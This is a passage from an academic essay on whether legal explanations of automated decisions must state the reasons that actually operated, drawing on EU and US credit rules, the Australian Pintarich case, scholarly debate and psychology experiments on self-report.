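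A good letter from a human caseworker would already contain the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role. The municipality would have to tell Parent A, for example, that software had compared the child's diagnosis with earlier cases and proposed a refusal, and that a caseworker had then reviewed the proposal. It could do this without knowing how the software compared the cases. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses the system, which has often bought it and may have no access to its internals. Article 86 therefore gives less support to a demand for mechanistic evidence than the GDPR ruling does, although it covers more decisions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

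The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the duties on high-risk systems. It may also have postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86, depending on how one reads the two together. The technical duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies. A delay confined to Chapter III would leave the right in force from August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a municipality could argue that until this rule applies, no system is legally high-risk and the right doesn't cover any. On the other hand, Article 86 refers directly to the systems on the Act's list, and people can use an explanation whether or not the software's maker has to meet technical standards yet.

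### What American lenders must tell applicants

American credit law offers the most direct test of equal treatment, because the same duty covers loan officers and scoring systems. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and the CFPB thinks listing more than four is unlikely to help.

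The commentary then applies this rule to decisions made by people and by credit scoring systems. In what it calls a judgmental system, where a person assesses the application, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed". In a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

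So a lender may not substitute a better-sounding reason for the real one, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. In Peter Norvig's loan example, skin colour decided the matter, so a notice citing too little collateral would be false even if the collateral really was too small. This rule fits premise 2 much less well than do the American cases in which appeal courts uphold a trial judge's result on other grounds.

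The wording for people is a little looser, however. A loan officer can review an applicant's income without being influenced by it, and the file will show only that she reviewed it. She may not know herself which factors decided the outcome. With a simple scoring system, the lender can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score most. The CFPB says the lender can do this by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who just passed or all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

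Suppose that a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 to pass:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 38 | 40 | 45 |
| Income | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 73 | 100 | 115 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 2 points short on payment history, 20 on income and 5 on length of residence, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 7, 15 and 20, so length of residence is the main reason. The CFPB accepts both methods. The lender must report factors that actually lowered the score, but which one counts as the principal reason depends partly on the comparison it chooses, even if the system is fully transparent.

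A neural network makes the calculation harder because it doesn't have to award separate points for each factor. The effect of a low income might depend on the applicant's debts and length of residence. A lender could change one factor at a time and record how the score changes, which again requires no access to the network's internals. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But those two methods start from the points awarded for each factor, which the network may never have produced, so it is hard to tell what the results should resemble.

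The notice can be very brief. The CFPB does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant gets an accurate reason but may not learn from it what to change. She would learn more if the lender showed how different data would alter the result, as the CJEU suggests. Whether a loan officer or a scoring system made the decision, the lender does not have to supply anything like a history of the reasoning, which supports the analogy argument's conclusion about what applicants are owed.

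Many lenders combine the two approaches, and the commentary ties the stated reasons to the stage or stages that led to the refusal. If the scoring system rejects the application, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the system had scored the same factors earlier. If the score falls into a grey band and a person makes the final assessment, the notice must draw on both. These distinctions would make little sense if the law required only reasons that could support a refusal.

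Regulation B, as reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, an online collection of legislation, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically". But according to BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a trade guide, an automated system falls into the contrasting category of judgmental systems if nobody has shown it to be statistically sound in the way the regulation requires. The guide is discussing when a lender may consider an applicant's age, which the law restricts less for a lender using a statistically sound system than for one relying on a loan officer's judgment. The CFPB allows the system to use age in its scoring, while in a judgmental assessment the lender may consider age only to determine some other element of creditworthiness that bears on the loan. To gain this freedom, the lender must prove that the system predicts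 well but does not have to explain how it works.

A language model that read and decided loan applications without such proof would apparently be judgmental for this purpose. However, the comment on judgmental systems refers to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and there would be no such person. The general requirement to describe the factors actually considered would still apply, but it would give the lender little help in identifying them.

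### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are so complex that they have trouble identifying those reasons. A CFPB press release (2023) repeated this for "black-box credit models" and announced a second circular, which warned lenders against treating the regulation's sample list of reasons as complete. A lender that picks the closest item on the list may give a reason that its model did not use. The second circular (CFPB, 2024) added that the notices giving applicants these reasons help to prevent and identify discrimination, because lenders have to explain their decisions.

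Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) counts 67 of them and notes that the bureau did not question their content or conclusions. The bureau's stated general reason was a policy of not issuing guidance. NCLC campaigns for consumers and has an interest in preserving the old interpretations. But the SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office, also treats the matter as open, describing the withdrawal as not necessarily final and expecting the bureau to continue its review (*CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025).

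The duty remains without the circulars because it comes from the statute, which still requires specific reasons, and the commentary, which still requires the factors actually considered or scored. Neither contains an exception for models that are hard to understand. But there is no longer an official statement that no such exception exists, and a lender may now be more willing to argue for one in court. That lender would in effect be asking for a more lenient standard than its own loan officers have to meet.

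### A letter without a decision

Equal treatment can also leave a person with fewer rights. An Australian example is the Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. After discussing the matter by phone with Pintarich and his accountant, an official entered some details into a computer template, and the system generated and sent a letter. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later pursued him for most of the interest.

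The official testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had not decided whether to cancel the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They reasoned that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed.

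The majority did look into the official's mind, which premise 1 might seem to rule out. They used his testimony, his notes of the phone calls and his later conduct to determine whether he had reached any conclusion at all. That question is far simpler than why he had reached one, and answering it requires no account of his brain. But their answer meant that the letter had no legal effect. In Australian federal law, a person's rights to judicial review and to a statement of reasons generally depend on there being a decision. If an automated refusal involves no mental process and is therefore not a decision, the person it affects could have trouble obtaining either.

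The case did not involve a fully automated system, and the majority thought such a situation would seldom arise. Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted this because officials increasingly work together with automated systems. He wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already made decisions in bulk by computer, and some statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, explicitly let a program make a decision that counts as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he feared, officials could disown a letter because it differed from what they had thought.

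Kerr's approach resembles the analogy argument, since he would judge the tax office by its outward conduct, regardless of what produced the letter. The majority draws a sharper line between people and machines by requiring a human mind, and a description of the software plays no part in its test. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a legal commentary, sets out the disagreement, and *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision" that accounts for automation. Pintarich tried unsuccessfully to take the case to Australia's highest court. LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warns that the tax office could now use the same argument about other automated letters.

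A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations, from December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in programs that make significant decisions or contribute substantially to them. These disclosures will tell the public that such programs exist, but they will not give someone like Pintarich an account of his own case or settle whether he has received a decision.

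### Equal duties and special ones

Of these rules, Regulation B comes closest to treating people and machines alike. It requires lenders to name the factors actually considered, whether a person or a machine made the decision, although a lender can prove compliance more easily for a simple scoring system than for a loan officer. The GDPR and Article 86 give people rights against decisions involving software that they would not have against a purely human decision. Under *Pintarich*, by contrast, a person who receives an automated letter may end up with less protection than one whose letter an official deliberately wrote.

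Lawmakers have therefore accepted only part of the analogy argument. They have accepted much of its conclusion, since none of these rules lets an applicant demand a description of a model's internals. But in Europe and in American credit law, they have not accepted the reason premise 2 gives for it. Those rules require a company to report the principles it actually applied or the factors it actually considered, so an untrue justification does not meet the requirement, however well written it is.

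A defender of the argument could reply that, for an ordinary credit score, companies can often find these factors by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. The lender has a list of factors, such as income and length of residence, and can test each one. There is no such list when a language model reads a whole application or a caseworker's notes. The model might respond to a diagnosis, a spelling mistake or a tone that nobody has a name for, and the lender or municipality has to think of such a factor before it can test whether it mattered. Examining the model's internal features might suggest candidates that nobody had considered. The rules let organisations use that method or any other, but they do not permit a false explanation, even when the true one is hard to find.

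## Justification or cause: what a legal explanation must give

Premise 2 is that a legal explanation justifies a decision and does not describe a mechanism. The European and American rules on automated decisions fit only part of this premise. But lawmakers can be wrong, and several scholars defend the premise as an account of what a legal explanation is for.

### Neurons and weights

Olsen and colleagues, three legal scholars and a professor of software engineering, base their argument on the purpose of the duty to give reasons. An explanation can show that a refusal is lawful, or help an appeal body review it, only if it connects the governing law to the facts that matter under that law. They therefore ask that Parent A's letter state the legal ground, the key facts and the link between them.

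Even a complete and accurate record of the caseworker's neural activity would not show Parent A how the municipality got from the child's illness to the refusal. Olsen and colleagues call such an account both insufficient and superfluous, and they apply the same reasoning to software. A description of an algorithm's calculations does not connect the illness to the statute either, so the municipality does not have to give Parent A one. They conclude that a decision is not invalid merely because the software that drafted it is opaque.

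This argument works for a list of weights, which is about as useful to Parent A as a list of neurons. But there are other ways to describe what software did. "The software treated the punctuation in the case notes as a sign of a weak claim" describes what produced the refusal, and Parent A could present it as it stands to an appeal body. The human counterpart is "the tone of the application irritated the caseworker". Someone who agrees that neurons are irrelevant can still think that the irritation matters.

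The Danish law that Olsen and colleagues summarise also goes further than their argument. Under the Danish Act on Public Administration, an explanation must cite the specific rules, the main considerations behind any use of discretion, and the facts that had considerable influence on the decision. They add that it must be truthful and "correctly set forth the grounds that led to the decision". In one case, a municipality refused to extend a sick man's compensation, citing a new declaration from his doctor. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the municipality for not specifying how the new declaration differed from the old one and how that difference had led to the refusal. A sound medical argument for refusing would have met this criticism only if it was also the municipality's own reason.

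Olsen and colleagues compare software drafting to translation in which a translator revises a first draft from Google Translate. The secrecy of Google's algorithm does not make the finished translation worse, because only the quality of the product matters. The comparison is fair where a competent reader can check the product against an original. It is weaker for Parent A's claim, because the word "serious" leaves room for judgement, and a skilled writer might produce a respectable letter for either outcome.

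The translator also revises the draft, whereas a busy caseworker may simply approve it. Critics fear that human review will become a rubber stamp. Olsen and colleagues answer that this is a problem only if the drafts are of lower legal quality than purely human decisions would have been. Their answer is consistent with judging only the product, but it means that the caseworker's review adds nothing essential when the drafts match human decisions in quality. It also depends on knowing that they do, and Olsen and colleagues propose a test for this.

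### The administrative Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Olsen and colleagues adapt it to casework, which they call the administrative Turing test. The municipality takes a share of its cases, say 10%, and has a caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision. Another caseworker receives the two drafts without knowing who or what wrote them, and a standard format makes the author's style harder to recognise. She decides which draft is more convincing and explains the outcome better to Parent A, then finalises and signs the decision. The algorithm later learns from the signed version.

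Olsen and colleagues describe the pass mark in two ways. When they introduce the test, they would allow algorithmic decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones. In the detailed procedure, the caseworker only has to pick the better draft, not guess who wrote it. A draft could be obviously machine-written and still be the better one. The second version fits premise 2 better, since it measures the quality of the justification.

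Olsen and colleagues also suggest splitting the whole caseload at random, with the algorithm drafting perhaps 80% of decisions and people drafting the rest. A caseworker would finalise every draft, and the algorithm would learn from all the results. Without new human work, it would either learn from its own output or keep repeating the practice in its original training data. Olsen and colleagues say that human caseworkers respond to a wider context, including matters outside the explicit law such as policy and the allocation of resources, and they consider this an advantage because it lets practice develop. But if a tight budget makes caseworkers stricter about what counts as serious, the budget is one of the actual reasons for their decisions, and a letter about the child's illness would probably leave it out.

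The blind comparison may not reveal that an algorithm relies on punctuation. Suppose the municipality decides 1,000 claims a year and has 100 of them drafted twice, and that punctuation changes the algorithm's outcome in 2% of claims. About two of the 100 pairs would then show the effect. The caseworker would see two disagreements, such as sometimes occur between colleagues, and neither draft would mention punctuation. Olsen and colleagues do expect comparisons between human and machine drafts, including statistical ones, to help expose rubber-stamping, and with enough pairs an analyst might find the pattern. But where both drafts refuse the claim on the same stated grounds, the test cannot show that the algorithm got there by another route. And if caseworkers were biased in the past, the algorithm may have learned that bias from them, so both drafts could share it.

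In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) describes the caseworker's "author blindness" as the test's special feature. He thinks the test suits areas with many similar written cases, such as land use or consumer complaints, but that many other decisions need a higher bar. He adds that applicants may accept a standard letter from a person but distrust the same words from a machine. His last caveat is that human-written refusals, as he describes them, usually contain boilerplate that gives the rules and says vaguely that the applicant did not meet the criteria. If software only has to match this, institutions may lose an opportunity to explain their decisions better.

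### Three stances

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) defend a similar conclusion by asking what level of description suits a decision. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three stances for explaining or predicting behaviour. The physical stance describes matter and forces. The design stance describes how the parts of a thing work together, and even a small child can use it to operate a video recorder without understanding the circuits. The intentional stance treats something as a rational agent that will act on its beliefs and desires.

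Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explanation refers only to her beliefs and desires. An account of her neurons would be enormously long, and her friends would learn less from it.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same form as Mary's. Both involve practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. The acceptable reasons differ, since a private person can decline to move to Auckland because she dislikes it, while an official needs a better reason. But in both cases people explain what they did from the intentional stance. They say why they chose one option over another, mention only the few factors that mattered most, and leave out whatever the listener does not need. When software supports or replaces this kind of reasoning, its users should therefore explain its decisions from the intentional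 stance too. People who demand to inspect its inner workings want a design-level explanation, which nobody expects of an official.

Their examples of suitable explanations come from car insurance. An insurer might tell a driver that frequent night trips raised his predicted risk of an accident, or that he would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night. The insurer can learn either fact by querying the system from outside. Either statement would be short and useful to the driver without describing a network's internals.

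But both are claims about what made a difference to the result. If night driving did not affect the driver's price, the insurer has told him something false, even if the danger of night driving would be a good reason to charge more. Likewise, if Mary stayed at home to avoid a former partner, wanting to save money does not explain it, however sensible it is to save. Zerilli and colleagues take no position on whether beliefs and desires are real and treat them as useful summaries of what goes on in the brain. Such a summary can still be wrong. If Mary also turns down a free dinner, her friends should start to doubt that she stayed at home to save money.

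The argument from Dennett's stances therefore concerns how detailed an explanation should be. It gives good grounds for leaving out the mechanism, but none for thinking that an explanation only has to justify the decision. Premise 2 conflates the two. A statement such as "we refused because the illness is not serious" is partly a claim about what caused the refusal, even though it doesn't describe a mechanism.

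### The reasons an official acted on

Sarid and Ben-Zvi agree that neurons are irrelevant to a legal explanation. They reject universal inscrutability because they think administrative lawyers look for motivating reasons, which people can usually supply. In one of their examples, a lactose-intolerant person declines a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. She has a motivating reason but no justifying one.

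Their legal evidence includes the census case, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a pretext, and *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*. In *Flannery*, the English Court of Appeal held that the parties, especially the loser, should be in no doubt why they won or lost. It added that having to give reasons concentrates the mind and makes a decision more likely to rest soundly on the evidence. Giving reasons improves the decision much less if the judge decides first and finds the reasons later, even if the finished text is the same.

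Sarid and Ben-Zvi call an algorithm inscrutable when it bases its predictions on subtle correlations in more data than anyone could take in. An agency that acts on such a prediction does not know which facts about the claimant counted. It could answer that the algorithm is accurate and well tested. Philosophers call this a second-order reason, meaning a reason to rely on a judgement rather than one that bears directly on the claim. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that such a reason can be enough under real uncertainty, when the facts do not favour any option. Here, however, facts about the claimant supposedly do favour one outcome, and the agency acts on them without being able to say what they are.

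Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses a benefit and will explain only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. The claimant never learns why the benefit was refused, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi doubt that the official has treated the claimant as a rational person worthy of respect. They consider this a drawback but do not call for a ban on such tools, because speed and accuracy may often outweigh it. They also think an agency is in a better position if a statute expressly allows it to use them.

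The objection assumes that people know their own reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that officials sometimes give false reasons without realising it, but argue that occasional mistakes do not make human reasoning inscrutable. Lawyers can challenge an official's account, partly because they think much as officials do. This describes how lawyers and officials ordinarily deal with each other, but does not establish how often officials' accounts are right, which is a question for psychologists.

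They were also writing about algorithms that make predictions without giving reasons, whereas a language model readily produces reasons in fluent legal prose. To apply to a language model, their objection has to be that those reasons may not be the considerations its output depended on.

### Whose motives count?

Slosser and Olsen reply that Sarid and Ben-Zvi wrongly tie justification to motivation. They take the objection to be that AI cannot produce justifying reasons because it has no motivations. They are right that a system without motives could set out sound legal grounds. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not need the link between justification and motivation, and their own cake example separates justifying reasons from motivating ones. They ask which grounds the decision-maker acted on, and showing that a model can write good grounds does not answer that question.

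The other part of the reply is more persuasive. Slosser and Olsen argue that if motivation matters in administrative law at all, it is the institution's motivation, so officials who have to elaborate on a decision should reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out their own. This suits bodies such as the Dover planning committee, which had no single mind to examine. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also accept that a complex body can have motivating reasons, and they expect agencies to present an official account of them, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks.

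It is still unclear how anyone would find out what the municipality's motivation was. The motivation might be its policy of refusing claims where the illness is not serious. The municipality could then cite that policy in every refusal, whatever actually happened, and "institutional motivation" would just mean a justification. Or the motivation might be what in fact led the municipality's procedure to refuse the claim. Someone would then have to check whether that was the illness or the punctuation, even if nobody cares about an individual caseworker's feelings.

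### A perfect forecast of a good judge

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if it wrote exactly what a good human judge would write. The argument begins with another of Dennett's ideas, Martians who know physics so well that they can predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts future texts from patterns of characters in existing ones. Both the Martians and the monster can predict a human judge's decisions word for word.

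Suppose people let these creatures decide cases, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can cite only particles and forces, and the monster can cite only patterns of characters. Neither answer justifies the payment. A human judge might give a bad justification, but would at least give one. This would not matter in other jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no normative basis. A newspaper could even print the monster's prediction of what its literary critic would have written about a new novel.

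The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds the opposite view. He would accept AI judges that write persuasive legal arguments, and he deliberately does not require them to explain why they reached their results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a bystander could also write a persuasive argument for the Martian's ruling afterwards, but the positions of particles would still not be a proper basis for it. In some disputes, no outcome is right until a legitimate procedure has settled the matter, and a human court's procedure is legitimate partly because it decides on reasons. A human judge could compensate by considering each case afresh, but that would make the AI's decision redundant, and an overworked judge might just approve the AI's text.

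All this assumes that an AI system's decisions rest on correlations and therefore cannot rest on reasons. That is true of the syntax monster by stipulation, but it is less obvious for a model whose refusal depends on the medical evidence about the child. The model has learned from past cases how such evidence correlates with refusals. But a caseworker also learns from past cases which illnesses count as serious, and it would take more argument to show that she responds to a reason while the model responds only to a correlation.

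Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes part of that argument in reply to people who say that human judges, too, ultimately decide by neural processes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that neural activity should be compared with the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and human reasoning with the algorithm's statistical processing. This usefully corrects the analogy argument, whose defenders tend to put neurons and algorithmic calculations on the same level. But if reasoning can arise from neurons, perhaps it can also arise from statistical processing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that human reasoning, unlike an algorithm's processes, cannot be reduced to the physical activity beneath it, and claims widespread agreement on this. Anyone who doubts that difference can accept the verdict on the monster without accepting it for every AI system.

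The argument does not support mechanistic interpretability either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says the defect would remain even if the basis of an AI's decisions were readily accessible, because an observer would find only more correlations. On this view, the remedy is to keep human judges, and some existing practices would also be unacceptable, such as judges copying payment orders from software into their judgments.

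### Two letters to Parent A

Suppose Parent A's file could go to either of two caseworkers, Inge or Lars. Inge would read the medical evidence, compare it with the statute and conclude that the illness is not serious. Lars dislikes Parent A, so he would decide to refuse and then look for a ground. He would send the same letter as Inge, and its reasons would be sound, because the evidence and the statute support a refusal.

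If an explanation only has to justify, Lars has explained his decision as well as Inge has explained hers. Slosser and Olsen write that what matters is the quality of the justifying reasons, "and only that", and the two letters give reasons of identical quality. The caseworker in the administrative Turing test would have no basis for choosing between them.

Defenders of this view can still condemn Lars for breaking a separate rule against bias, which the duty to give reasons was never meant to enforce. Separating the two is reasonable, but applying the rule against bias requires evidence of why Lars refused, and his letter contains none. Premise 2 would then be true of letters, but operative reasons could still be relevant to the people who check decisions.

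Alternatively, they can say that the municipality refused on the statutory ground, whatever Lars felt. That is plausible if a colleague considered the claim independently and agreed. If Lars decided alone, only his dislike moved the municipality to refuse. His letter also seems to breach the Danish rule that Olsen and colleagues report, although everything it says about the illness and the statute is correct. Its false claim is that the municipality refused *because* the illness was not serious. A strict defender of justification would have to call the Danish rule mistaken.

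The case also poses a problem for the other side. Suppose an appeal body discovers the truth and sends the claim to Inge, and Parent A receives the same letter again. Sarid and Ben-Zvi could say that Parent A was owed respect as a rational person, but that may be little comfort to someone who still has no money. The practical harm is easier to see across several claims. Because "serious" leaves room for judgement, Lars can refuse one borderline claim and grant a similar one from a parent he likes. He can send each parent a letter giving acceptable reasons, and neither letter would show the unfairness.

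Motives can also be mixed. Lars's dislike might make him read the file more closely than usual and find that the illness does not qualify. If he would have granted the claim had the illness been serious, and would have refused the same claim from a parent he liked, then he refused this one because of the statute, and his letter is true. We can ask what would have changed his decision without examining his neurons.

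They apply equally well to software. Suppose two municipalities use different language models that produce the same letter to Parent A. The first model's refusal depended on the medical evidence, and the second's on the punctuation in the case notes. Someone who looks only at the justification has to treat the two letters alike, and so does Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who would find correlations behind both. Someone who insists on motives may also see no difference, if neither model has any. But Parent A has good reason to care which model handled the claim, because better medical evidence might change the first model's answer but not the second's.

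The two models differ in their operative reasons, and we can describe that difference without deciding whether a model has motives or can reason. Premise 2 is therefore right that the letter need not describe a mechanism, but it is wrong if it means that the letter need only justify the decision. When a municipality writes that it refused Parent A because the illness was not serious, it also makes a claim about what led to the refusal. If it has never checked what its model responds to, it can vouch for what the letter says about the law and the medicine, but not for that claim.

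## How well people know why they decided

Premise 3 compares AI systems with people, so if it is about reporting operative reasons, we need to know how well people report theirs. Experiments with shoppers and students suggest that people are often wrong about why they chose something. A caseworker may therefore be wrong about why she decided, even though she made the decision herself and seems better placed to explain it than a municipality that has never tested its model. There is less evidence about judges, and it is harder to interpret.

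### Stockings and photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic source for Norvig's point that people decide first and explain afterwards. In one of their experiments, 52 people in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

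Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements, so they name a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Their explanation is right whenever the real cause is obvious. A caseworker who explains herself this way will say that she refused Parent A's claim because the child's illness was not serious enough. She will be correct if that was why she refused, but she will give the same reason if she refused because the tone of the application irritated her.

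In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that their actual choice lacked. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. If the same is true of decision letters, an appeal body could not tell from how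 a reason reads whether it was invented.

This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it leaves open whether their explanations are false when nobody has tricked them. The stakes were also very low, and participants had little reason to remember a face they had seen for a few seconds.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants return to the moment of choosing and describe, step by step, what they had looked at and felt. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. The researchers accept that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware of it with the right guidance. The result does not fully support this conclusion, because someone can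 remember which face she chose and still be wrong about why. Even so, it suggests that human self-report can be better than an unprepared answer in a shop. However, caseworkers do not normally get such an interview before they write a letter.

### Two generals on appeal

Judges might know their reasons better than shoppers do, because they have professional training, hear both sides and expect to have to defend their conclusions. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested this with 32 US federal judges, who had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying an army that committed them. The only legal question was whether a conviction required help directed specifically at the crimes or just substantial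 help.

The experiment randomly varied which earlier tribunal decision each judge received and who the general was. The decision either favoured or rejected the general's legal argument. The general was either a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb nationalist who mocked the tribunal. His character could be relevant to the length of his sentence but not to whether he was guilty.

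Law professors predicted that the earlier decision would influence the judges more than the general's character. The earlier decision had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two generals' convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed the earlier decision, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the general's character.

This experiment is the best evidence that judges' stated reasons can leave out one that affected their decision, but it included only 32 people. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended it to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. For the judges outside the United States, they also added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's actual decision to acquit the real general on the same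 facts, with the names changed.

Judges in this larger group upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance. It also doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding, because the sample includes 29 of the original American judges. If the earlier 45% was a difference in percentage points, those 29 judges account for about four of the nine points, and the gap among the other 270 was only about five.

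The effect of precedent was smaller still. Judges who received the weak precedent in the general's favour upheld his conviction five percentage points less often than judges who received the precedent against him, and those who received the strong one did so six points less often. Neither difference was significant. Among judges who cited the precedent in their reasons, the differences were ten and eleven points, but again not significant. Spamann and colleagues infer that precedent has little effect in such cases, "whatever its rhetorical appeal".

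That may be too strong. Their estimate of the strong precedent's effect is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of upholding the conviction under two precedents. The ratio could plausibly be as high as 4, which is enough to lower the share of judges upholding a conviction from 80% to 50%. The data therefore do not show that judges who cited the precedent were wrong about its influence on them. A judge may also have sincerely relied on a precedent even if they would have reached the same result without it.

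The judges then chose a prison sentence after reading instructions that used a randomly drawn example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Raising the example by 15 years lengthened their sentences by about a year and a half on average. But the judges had already submitted their reasons and did not have to explain the sentence, so we don't know whether they would have noticed this influence.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, provide the main contrary evidence. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and varied the law, the form of the legal rule and how sympathetic the parties were. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. An ordinary accident may arouse less feeling than the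 war crimes in the 2016 experiment, and the 2016 result may also have been partly luck, since small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) suggests that studying law students, who are easier to recruit, would not settle the question. The study compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools in an experiment of the same kind. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The design and the number of judges are so close to those of the 2016 study that the results may not be new evidence about judges. But the difference between the two groups is a reason not to assume that findings about one group, including Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, hold for another.

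### Silence and ignorance

A judge who leaves the general's character out of her reasons may not know that it influenced her, or she may know and prefer not to say so. Her stated reasons are incomplete in both cases, but she lacks self-knowledge only in the first. The experiments compared decisions with written reasons, and that comparison does not show which case applies.

Judges in China are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in past surveys most of them said that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) analysed the Chinese part of the war crimes experiment separately and found that precedent seemed to influence the outcome. The judges also spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and usually turned to the cases first, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons.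 The rule against citing precedent could explain this omission, but it explains the survey answers less well, unless judges gave the officially correct answer there too. The result needs some caution because it concerns 47 judges from one of seven countries, and the seven together showed no clear effect.

The computer in these experiments recorded which documents each judge had open and when, so the researchers could study how the judges worked without relying on the judges' own accounts. Spamann and colleagues compare this record to a brain scan, which is partial but still informative. It is closer to the prosecutors' notes in *Foster*, because both were made during the work and can be compared with the reasons given later. Such a record can show that a judge had a precedent open for ten minutes, but not what she thought of it.

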